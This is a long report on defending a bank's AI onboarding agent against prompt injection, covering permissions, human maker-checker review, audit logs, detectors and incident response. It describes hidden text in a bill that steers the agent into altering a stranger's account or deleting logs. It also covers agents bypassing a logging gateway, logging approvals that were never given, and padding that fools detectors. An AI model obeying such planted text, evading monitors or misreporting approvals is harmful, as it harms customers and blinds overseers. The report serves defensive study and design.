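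The researchers did not adapt their attacks to each defence, and PIGuard's results showed how misleading a 0.0% success rate from fixed attacks can be. Ma and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, and success rates stayed low against both CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence that restricts an agent's tools and isolates suspected injections.

### What CaMeL costs in finished work

The privileged model has to write its program without seeing the documents, which makes some tasks harder. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't adapt when a file contains something unexpected. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average,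 but by less than one point for the two strongest. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add a warning, partly because the programs it writes are long.

Those tasks allow only a rough estimate, because they were not bank applications. If CaMeL prevented the invented bank's agent from finishing 13.4% of its cases, staff would have to finish another 268 a day. At the $5 a file used earlier for the look-back, that would cost about $489,000 a year, and probably more, since completing an application takes longer than checking an old one. Theft in the same example came to $150,000 a year. CaMeL would pay for itself only if it prevented that theft and also a $2 million look-back about once every six years.

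The case for CaMeL is weaker for a bank that already compares customer numbers, a simple check that protects the stranger with almost no downside. It is weaker still with a model like GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating that result as immunity, because adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL makes most sense for an agent with many powerful tools whose safe uses are hard to list in a table.

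For standard applications, the bank could get much of the benefit by writing the plan by hand and using the model only to extract data. This would work less well for the exceptions that banks wanted an agent to handle, such as when a company registry entry shows a new name that requires another sanctions search.

### Permitted changes that are still wrong

Permissions control where the agent can write, but do little to ensure that a permitted value is true. An applicant who submits a forged electricity bill and types the same false address into the form passes every check in the policy table, because the record, the field and the value all match. The bank has to detect the forgery through its KYC checks, as it did before it had an agent.

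The risk rating is harder to protect because the agent has to use judgement to set it. Suppose the bank's plan assigns a low rating to salaried employees with a local address and a medium rating to owners of cash businesses. Planted text leads the quarantined model to report that the owner of a currency exchange is a teacher. The program then takes the plan's low-risk branch. Untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan, but it can influence which existing steps the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", and neither CaMeL nor multi-CaMeL prevents it.

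A bank could still narrow the permission by starting every applicant at a medium risk rating and letting the agent raise the rating but not lower it. An injection could then inconvenience an honest applicant, but it could not get a criminal a lightly monitored account. However, every low-risk customer would have to answer extra questions or wait for someone to lower the rating. Alternatively, fixed code could calculate the rating from facts that the bank has confirmed elsewhere, such as an employer's own record of the applicant's job. An attacker would then gain little from the hidden text, but the bank would have to pay for the confirmation.

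With these limits, an attacker can achieve roughly what a skilled forger could. Injection may still be easier than forgery, since a genuine bill with added white text may show few signs of tampering. But the harm is confined to the applicant's own case, so the bank doesn't have to investigate which other customers the bill affected.

### Refusals and widening permissions

Every limit will sometimes refuse a legitimate change. For the married couple who share an email address, the policy table would stop the agent from changing the spouse's record to resolve the conflict. If 3% of applications need a change that the policy refuses, staff receive 60 extra files a day, which at ten minutes each is ten hours of work. That is a modest amount of work, but the staff who do it can ask for the policy to be loosened. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards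 less controlled alternatives, such as a shared staff login that lets the agent edit anything.

Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, defends tight limits on AI agents by comparing them with human staff. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) quotes him asking, "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?" Menon was talking about clients' investments, but the comparison also works for onboarding. No bank would want a clerk to change one customer's email address because of a sentence on another person's bill. The comparison is less helpful where a bank gives its clerks wide access and relies on their common sense, because the same access is riskier when given to an agent.

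A more serious objection is that permissions tend to grow. Each exception seems reasonable to the person who requests it, and few people ask to have a permission removed. EFR uses the term "drift" for changes to tools, instructions or policies that leave an agent with more autonomy than anyone approved. Drift can happen without a decision by the bank. OpenAI notes that a supplier's update may give a read-only connection the ability to write. Tymshare's compiler became dangerous in a similar way.

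Some systems change the agent's permissions with the task. *CapLite* describes one of them, Progent, which generates a policy from the user's request, checks each tool call against it, and updates it after every successful call. Read tools on Progent's approved list are always available. Because the agent can receive the permissions a particular case requires, there is less pressure to grant it wide permanent ones. But if a model writes the update after reading an applicant's document, text in the document might influence the permissions as well as the actions. CapLite's developers designed it for small models, and it does not have the model write any of the security rules. Onboarding is repetitive enough for a bank to do the same and have people write the policy once.

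The remaining defence against drift is routine maintenance. OpenAI recommends blocking newly added actions until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed them, and making extra access expire unless someone renews it. EFR would have the bank continuously check its agent's planned actions against the policy and ensure that the agent cannot change its own permissions. The invented bank could also keep a copy of the attacker's electricity bill and submit it to a test version of the system whenever anyone changes a tool, an instruction or a rule. The test should replace the model with a program that always follows the hidden text, because a model that ignored the text could let the test pass even if a check were missing.

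## Review of account changes by a human supervisor

A policy check can compare two customer numbers, but it cannot determine whether the customer with the savings account from 2015 really wants a new phone number. Someone other than whoever proposed the change has to judge that request under banks' maker-checker rule.

### Maker and checker before AI

Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk executive at Citi, supports the rule because everybody makes a mistake sooner or later, and a second person may notice something odd. The rule also makes fraud harder. SAPinsider's *Monitor Sensitive Fields with R/3's Dual Control Functionality*, an article about an older business system, warns that an employee who can both edit supplier records and post payments could invent a supplier and pay its fictitious invoices. If a colleague has to approve every new supplier, the fraudster needs that colleague to be complicit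 or careless.

Software vendors differ in how widely they apply the rule. Oracle's *Maker – Checker* describes payments software in which a second user with the necessary rights has to authorise every operation. The SAP system required a second person only for sensitive changes to customer and supplier records, so a firm could let more employees make routine corrections.

An onboarding agent can be the maker, who proposes an account change, but the checker, who approves it, should be a person and not a second copy of the same model. The bank also has to keep proposed changes separate from saved ones, so *Update customer* should put a new phone number in a queue, and the core banking system should save it only after a supervisor approves it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control", and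 the same applies to reviewing a new phone number after a thief has used it.

### Who asked, whose record, what evidence

Before approving a change, the supervisor must establish who asked for it, whether that person has authority over the record, and what evidence supports the new value. In the running example, the request comes from text in an applicant's electricity bill. The applicant has no authority over the stranger's record, and nothing in the file suggests that the stranger has a new email address. Any one of these facts is enough reason for the supervisor to refuse the change.

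The savings customer's correction looks different because the customer has logged in to the old account, typed the new number into the form and entered a passcode sent to the old phone. A supervisor can approve the correction in seconds.

Risk ratings take longer to review because the bank has the authority to set them, and the supervisor has to decide whether the agent followed the bank's procedure. If the agent rated an applicant low-risk because a document says they are a teacher, the supervisor needs evidence of the job from another source, since rereading the document would repeat the agent's mistake of relying on it alone.

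### The agent's own summary

Suppose the supervisor sees only a note from the agent: "Existing customer's contact details out of date. Updated from supporting document." The note omits that the supporting document belongs to someone else, and a supervisor who relies on the note is trusting the model that the attacker has just misled.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, with 12 employees of a large technology firm, one participant had the agent order a pizza and side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket contained two. Across the three studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

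In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigating fraud cases could depart from a conventional classifier's verdict if it explained why. The paper reports that the agent's coherent explanations produced misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement.

More information helps supervisors review an agent's actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can detect the problem only from the file's history.

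Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions, and saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
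| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

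### A screen for the stranger's record

The display with the fewest unsafe approvals showed the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and a single statement of that action's combined effect, linked to the recorded events. A bank could build its approval screen in much the same way. In the running example, the supervisor would see the following.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
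|---|---|
| Warning | The record belongs to someone other than the applicant |
| Open application | The attacker's name and application number |
| Record to change | The existing customer's name, customer number and date of joining |
| Email address | The old value beside the new one |
| Phone number | The old value beside the new one |
| Request from the customer | None on file |
| Source of the new values | The applicant's electricity bill, opened at the relevant passage |

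Fixed code should fill in every line from the bank's own records. If the agent's explanation is shown at all, the bank should label it as the agent's and put it last.

The supervisor can't see the white text in the bill's PDF, so the screen should show the extracted text next to the page image and highlight any words that appear only in the extraction.

The warning goes further than the display in the experiment, which described the consequence and left reviewers to decide whether it broke the rules. A bank can be blunter because a mismatch between two customer numbers is a fact. If the change involves an unrelated stranger, it is better for a policy check to refuse it than for a person to review it. The warning is for the exceptions that a bank sends to staff, such as a married couple sharing an email address or a relative with power of attorney.

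Approval should cover only the values on the screen. If the agent changes the phone number after the supervisor approves it, the supervisor has to approve it again. Approving a general plan such as "update the existing customer's contact details" is not enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who sees only a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details, and here the error is in the customer number.

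Reviewers in the experiment still approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either of the two fullest displays when the violation depended on links across several steps. If the agent took the new phone number from a case summary, for example, the screen would have to show that the number originally came from the bill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces do not support that much mental work.

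### Asking the customer at the old address

Even when a request looks proper to the supervisor, only the customer knows whether they made it. The accounting firm Wolf & Company recommends notifying customers of account changes, for example by a letter to the last address on record. It considers this an especially strong control when the system sends the notice automatically.

The message asking a customer to confirm a change has to go to the contact details the bank held before the change. At the invented bank, the real customer would get a text on their old phone asking whether they had requested a new number, and would answer no. A code sent to the new phone would reach only the attacker, as happened with Instagram's recovery tool.

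The bank should hold an account change until the customer confirms it. If the bank saves the change first and sends a notice afterwards, a thief may finish the theft before the customer reads the notice. EFR recommends that approval gates have a time limit and a route to someone more senior. If the time runs out before the customer confirms, the bank should keep the old details, because a customer who is asleep or abroad has not agreed to the change.

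Customers who have lost both their old phone and access to their old mailbox need another way to confirm a change, such as showing a passport at a branch, and thieves will try that route too. A thief who has broken into a customer's mailbox can also answer the bank's email, and if an attack replaced the phone number last week, the number now on file is the attacker's. The bank can reduce both risks by contacting the customer in two ways and not relying on any detail that changed recently, such as in the past month. It should also keep the agent out of the exchange by sending a fixed message and using ordinary code to record the answer.

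### 200 staff hours a day, or four

All the figures in this example are invented. If each of the 2,000 daily applications involves three changes, and a supervisor needs two minutes for each change, reviewing everything takes

2,000 × 3 × 2 minutes = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours a day

That is 25 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. At $30 an hour, they cost about $2.2 million a year, far more than the $150,000 that thieves take in the earlier example.

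Suppose that 2% of the changes, or 120 a day, affect existing customers' details. Reviewing only those takes

120 × 2 minutes = 240 minutes, or four hours a day

This review costs about $44,000 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents three in ten of the thefts, even without counting the cost of a look-back it might avoid.

Two minutes is enough to compare names and phone numbers on a good screen, which took the volunteers in the experiment about half a minute, but not to investigate a file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court ruled for the creditor, usually because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files of about 55 pages. Of the 188 approved cases the researchers audited,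 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment and 10% should have led to a smaller award. The researchers' own assistants, working from detailed guidelines, took 14 minutes per case.

### Which changes to hold

EFR advises firms to define which of an agent's actions are critical and which approvals each one requires. Fixed code should then select changes for the supervisor to review, based on the record and field affected. The agent's confidence is a poor basis for selection, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may still be confident.

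The invented bank could hold every change to an existing customer's email address, phone number, postal address, authorised users or limits, and any reduction in their risk rating, for a supervisor to review. A supervisor need not review changes that are plainly forbidden. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that traces where an agent's files came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. It cut harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending cases to a person when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide.

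The other 5,880 changes a day go through without review. They affect only new applicants' records, so they can't redirect an existing customer's password resets. But the agent can still save a wrong address, and planted text can still make it give a criminal a low risk rating. Reviewing all 2,000 new ratings would take another 67 hours a day.

A bank can also check a random sample of the account changes that were not flagged for review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks on American food-assistance payments and compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with reviewing some unflagged cases as well. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, while 27 met it by reviewing both kinds.

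Sampling catches common errors much more reliably than rare attacks. A 1% sample at the invented bank is about 59 changes a day, which take about two hours to review. If the agent gets one change in a hundred wrong, the sample will contain an error roughly every other day. If attackers cause ten of the otherwise unreviewed changes in a year, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 10%.

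### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a task similar to document checking. They showed 2,784 online workers emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, and asked whether the figures were right. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI mattered most, and sceptical participants caught more errors than those who favoured it. A bank that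 requires a written explanation for every refusal but only a click for an approval therefore encourages reviewers to approve.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether they were given a system designed to be fair or a discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Supervisors may catch wrongful account changes more reliably, because one screen can show that a record belongs to the wrong person, while discrimination is hard to see in a single loan decision.

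Other evidence suggests that training and familiarity with the work help people resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not, and all four of the latter used experts doing tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that online workers have little reason to check carefully because they earn more by finishing quickly. Bank supervisors have more expertise and more at stake, but they have the same reason to hurry if their manager judges them by the number of files they clear.

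AI can also make reviewers better. Worledge and colleagues gave law students an assistant that checked each legal requirement and cited the passages in the court file that supported its recommendation. Across 66 students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their own improved display on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Neither experiment included text planted by an attacker, so the law students' gains might not carry over to reviewers whose assistant has read a bill containing such text.

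### Approving by habit

In most of these experiments, reviewers saw mistakes often. At the invented bank, ten successful attacks a year would be spread among about 44,000 reviewed changes, so supervisors would see one roughly every five weeks. After checking thousands of ordinary phone numbers, they may approve the next one without reading it. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when bad requests are rare. If they are right, their figure of 24.2% is too optimistic for a bank.

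*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that sending supervisors fewer requests, the usual remedy, is enough. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set general rules for when the agent should ask. They received an average of 10.9 requests rather than 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them.

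The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of requests, since the second group's own rules determined which actions they saw. Some of the actions were also tempting, whereas a bank supervisor has no such temptation when reviewing a customer's new phone number. Still, cutting the queue from 6,000 changes a day to 120 only gives supervisors time to look carefully, so the bank needs another way to find out whether they do.

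The bank can test its supervisors by planting false account changes among the real ones. If it adds six a day to the 120 real changes, about one request in 21 is bad, and the extra reviews take 12 minutes a day. After 20 days, the bank has 120 test results, enough to estimate the share of bad changes that supervisors approve to within about eight percentage points. The tests must use dummy records, so that a mistaken approval harms no one, and they must vary, or supervisors will learn to recognise the tests instead of the attacks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly recommends judging oversight by what people detect, not by whether there is an approval button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as an organisational problem first and an interface design problem second. A manager who sees the test results can, for example, shorten shifts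 or stop rewarding speed.

The bank could also require two supervisors to approve each change. If each approves 24.2% of unsafe changes and their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 5.9%. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because some cases are harder than others and each supervisor may count on the other to check. Hiding the first decision from the second supervisor would remove some of this overlap. Requiring two approvals would also block more honest customers. At the experiment's rates, one supervisor would wrongly refuse 17 of the 120 changes a day and two would wrongly refuse about 32, although bank staff comparing names on a clear screen should do better.

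A second supervisor would double the work to eight hours a day, which may seem excessive for a phone number, but two people would again look at every request. Before the bank had an agent, a clerk proposed the change and a supervisor approved it. With an agent as the maker and one supervisor as the checker, the supervisor is the only person who looks at the request.

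## Audit logs, detection and reversal of changes

Supervisors at the invented bank will sometimes approve a bad change, and most changes go through without review. To find and undo bad changes, the bank needs an audit log, a lasting record of who or what took each action, when, and on what basis. Most databases already keep a log, but it usually leaves out the basis.

### Two matching lines in the database log

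Suppose the agent replaces two phone numbers on the same morning, one for the savings customer from 2015, who asked for the change, and one for the stranger named in the hidden instruction. An ordinary database log would contain one line for each change.

| Time | User | Action | Customer | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | onboarding-agent | update customer | 3319027 | Phone | Saved |
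| 10:57:31 | onboarding-agent | update customer | 5580146 | Phone | Saved |

Both lines show a valid agent making a valid change. The database receives only the agent's credentials and the tool call, so it can't record anything else. The second line looks wrong only to someone who knows whose application was open at 10:57, and that information is in another system.

Some draft standards would allow even less detailed logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard for authorising agents. Its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A bank that logged only those fields could record *update customer* calls without customer numbers.

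### One entry in full

The bank and the following entry are invented. The entry describes the change to the stranger's phone number, made before the bank added any policy check or supervisor review.

| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213, at 10:57:31 | Log service |
| Agent identity | onboarding-agent-02 | Login service |
| Session and application | S-7741, application A-20968 | Case system |
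| Applicant | The attacker's name, with no existing customer number | Case system |
| Tool and parameters | *Update customer*, customer 5580146, phone, new number | Tool software |
| Old and new values | Number ending 0142, replaced by number ending 0199 | Customer database |
| Text the model had read | Application form and electricity bill, with a copy of the extracted text | Document reader |
| Model and instructions | Model version 5.1, instructions version 12 | Model server |
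| Policy check | None | Tool software |
| Approver | None | Approval system |

An investigator can now see that the application and the record belonged to different people, and that the extracted text contains the hidden instruction. The entry lists everything the model had read, but the investigator can't prove from it which sentence caused the change. Staff can test whether the suspicious text did by running the same model version on the file with and without it, several times each because the output may vary.

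The last column matters because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction might also record a false approval. Zhao describes a constructed case in which an agent emails a document outside its firm. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that email. The firm's policy required that permission, so the email broke the policy even if the user did confirm it. A bank should take the approver's name and the exact values approved from its approval system.

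### Chaining the entries

A log is useful evidence only if the bank can tell whether someone has altered it. A common method is to chain the entries together with hashes:

1. The log service puts the first entry through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. Changing one digit of a phone number produces a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to write a second entry with the same code.
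2. The service copies that code into the second entry, then hashes the second entry with the code included.
3. It does the same for every later entry.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates all the codes and compares them with the stored ones.

In symbols, the hash of entry *n* is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes the phone number in entry 48,213, the code stored in entry 48,214 no longer matches.

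A person who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the start of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic sequences, therefore recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else, for example with a second party. If the invented bank deposited both every hour, an insider could secretly rewrite at most the last hour's entries, which cover about 83 applications.

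The second party should be outside the bank's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if everything stays within the log operator's own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Its design stores the evidence on a blockchain but allows trusted timestamping services as an alternative. A timestamping service would be simpler for one bank's onboarding log.

### An invoice that tells the agent to delete the log

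EFR describes a hypothetical invoice with hidden instructions for a bank's agent to delete the audit logs after processing it. If the invented bank's agent could delete its audit logs, the attacker could add the same instruction to the electricity bill. The agent would then replace the stranger's phone number and delete the record of the change.

EFR mainly recommends stripping hidden text from the invoice and having a validator reject any plan that contains "delete logs". Both measures are worth having, but an attacker can reword the request. EFR also recommends that agents be unable to modify logs, which works whatever the invoice contains. The bank should also prevent the agent from adding log entries, since it could otherwise record an approval that was never given.

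*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a design that follows this rule. A gateway on a separate computer checks each tool call and writes the decision to a hash-chained log. The agent has no credentials for that computer. But when Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The action would have been missing from the gateway's log, even though the log would have passed every hash check.

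Hashes protect the entries in a log but can't reveal an entry that was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. To find missing entries, the bank has to compare the audit log with a record that no change can bypass, such as the customer database's list of saved changes. A saved change with no log entry means that the agent, or someone using its credentials, reached the database by another route. A log entry with no saved change may mean that the write failed or that someone faked the entry.

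This comparison also determines what the bank can honestly tell an auditor. Suppose the bank claims that a person approved every change to an existing customer's phone number in October. Under Zhao's rules, one proven exception contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the bank must show that it recorded every change and that a person approved each one. If a week of approval records is missing, the claim is undecidable unless a surviving record proves an exception.

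### Sixty false alerts for three bad changes

Suppose three of the 6,000 changes on one day are unauthorised, which is far more than the ten successful attacks a year in the earlier example. A statistical detector gives each change a score for how unusual it looks. It catches 90% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

3 × 0.90 = 2.7 true alerts

5,997 × 0.01 ≈ 60 false alerts

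Only about 4% of the alerts are correct. Staff spend ten minutes on each alert, which adds up to more than ten hours a day. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 2,200 good changes. If there were ten bad changes a year, the same detector would produce about 22,000 false alerts and nine true ones over that year.

A fixed rule does much better here. It flags any change to a record that doesn't belong to the applicant whose case is open. This catches every change to a stranger's record, provided the bank has recorded the applicant correctly. The few false alerts come from cases such as a relative with power of attorney. But a bank that can write this rule can also use it in a policy check that refuses the change, instead of reporting it afterwards.

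The rule is still worth running as an alarm on the database's list of saved changes. Once the policy check is in place, the alarm should go off only for exceptions that staff have approved. Any other alert means the check has a bug or something has bypassed it.

### How trained detectors perform

Researchers have built many detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs of an attack. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal pattern of an agent's work and flags departures from it. Its test covers healthcare and corporate procurement. Procurement, like onboarding, follows fixed procedures. Zavrak (2026) reports in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* that TraceAegis achieved an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

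About half the sessions in that test were abnormal, but almost all sessions at a bank are normal. A detector that caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of normal sessions would score 0.94 on such a test. The same detector would raise about 120 false alerts a day at the invented bank, which receives 2,000 applications a day.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem throughout the field. They examined eleven evaluations, and in those that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. They also tested AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that uses a language model to compare the user's request with the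 agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| Order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 |
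| Meaning of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 |
| Words in the whole session | 0.999 | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 |

The four trained detectors did no better than guessing on the new sessions, partly because they had learned accidental patterns in the training data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones, so a detector could score well by looking for the year.

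The detector in the third row reconstructs the design in *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). The original had an F1 score of 0.983 on AgentDrift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, which is good practice, but all the sessions came from the same synthetic source. Abbasi and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the original DriftNet would fail elsewhere, but a bank would be unwise to rely on it without testing it on the bank's own sessions.

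AlignmentCheck did carry over, perhaps because it checks whether an action serves the request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and wrongly flagged 4% of the ordinary sessions. On AgentDrift, which includes harmless sessions designed to look suspicious, it wrongly flagged 31%. The invented bank could therefore expect from about 76 to 626 false alerts a day, too wide a range for planning a team.

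Attackers can also change what a detector measures. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text containing each planted instruction, the share of attacks that the first detector in the table caught fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer texts would still have misled the agent, but an attacker could easily add a page of ordinary terms and conditions to a utility bill.

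Changed values are particularly hard to detect. In Zavrak's test, a detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both the details of a tool call and the tool's response, but only 37% of those that altered the details alone. The 37% figure comes from only 57 attacks, but it suggests that a detector would often miss an attack like the earlier example, in which a dishonest broker got the agent to save the wrong phone number in the right customer's record.

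The bank could instead scan the documents for planted instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested such filters on harmless material that agents had received from their tools. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of this material in AgentDojo, while a Horizon-Labs filter flagged none. A third filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the AgentDojo material. The bank can therefore learn little from a vendor's figure for emails about how often its filter will stop an honest application.

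An onboarding agent is easier to monitor than most agents in these tests because it uses the same six tools for the same procedure every day. A bank could train a detector on its own sessions, but these would include few real attacks, so the bank would have to create most of the attack examples itself.

### What is left for monitoring to find

With the policy check in place, the most useful alerts come from the tool calls it refuses. If the model tries to search for a stranger or change the stranger's email address, something in the file probably prompted the call. Staff need to read the file, because some refusals will have innocent causes, such as the married couple who share an inbox. If the file does contain an attack, the attack has failed, but staff can now look for other files like it.

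The bank can also look for suspicious patterns in account changes. If the same new phone number appears in the records of five unrelated customers, that suggests one attacker changed all five. An attacker can avoid this pattern by using a different number for each customer. A new phone number followed within hours by a password reset and a large payment to a new payee suggests an account takeover, whether it began with a hidden instruction, an impostor or a clerk's mistake. This pattern is harder to avoid because the attacker has to move the money out, although they can still avoid it by waiting longer between steps.

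False risk ratings are the hardest to find. EFR recommends tracking how an agent's decisions are distributed over time. If the share of low ratings rises from 70% to 75% after a model update, staff will notice the 100 extra low ratings a day. One criminal with a false low rating raises the share by only 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice. To find individual cases, the bank has to rely on random checks and later account activity.

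### From suspension to notification

The reporting deadlines start when staff find the hidden instruction. Staff should first suspend the agent's write access by both stopping the program and cancelling its credentials. The agent can keep reading applications and drafting changes for staff to enter. Staff should also copy the log and the electricity bill before anyone alters the case file.

Next, the bank freezes the affected accounts. It blocks password resets, new payees and outgoing payments, logs out anyone using the accounts and cancels unused reset links. At first staff know of only one victim, but they can run the fixed rule over the log and freeze every account whose details the agent changed during somebody else's application. A much wider freeze would also stop the thief, but it would prevent other customers from buying essentials such as food.

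Staff then find every session that read the same source. Searching for the bill's hash finds only exact copies, so they should also search the extracted text for similar wording and the database for the attacker's email address and phone number. If the agent copied the instruction into a case summary, they should also check every session that retrieved the summary. AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI*, a guide for financial firms, recommends preserving a request's original source as the request passes between agents, which makes this search possible.

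A tool like DriftNet could help staff find which of the agent's actions to reverse after a long session, though they would have to confirm each one. It labels each step as ordinary, as the point where the injected instruction entered, as hijacked, or as containing an instruction that the agent resisted. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's synthetic test, it identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked sessions.

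Staff should then restore the old values one field at a time, because restoring last night's copy of the whole database would also erase the day's genuine changes. The most recent old value may be wrong. If the attacker changed a customer's phone number on Friday and again on Sunday, undoing Sunday's change restores Friday's false number. Staff need the last value that the customer requested or confirmed. They should record each correction as a new log entry and send it to every other system that copied the false value. A new applicant's risk rating has no earlier value to restore, so staff have to repeat the KYC checks.

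Finally, the bank tells customers what happened, using the contact details it held before the attack. The message should list the fields that changed, the dates, and any payments the bank is investigating. Before the bank unfreezes an account, the customer should prove their identity with something the attacker could not have read in the account, such as a passport shown at a branch.

### 44 days

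Meta followed a similar order after the Instagram takeovers, but five days after the discovery it still said it intended to notify the affected users.

The earlier and larger delay was the 44 days between the start of the breach and its discovery, based on the dates in Meta's filing in Maine, which Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* also reports. The 20,225 people affected work out to an average of about 460 a day, but the real pattern was probably uneven because instructions for the attack spread widely only at the end of May.

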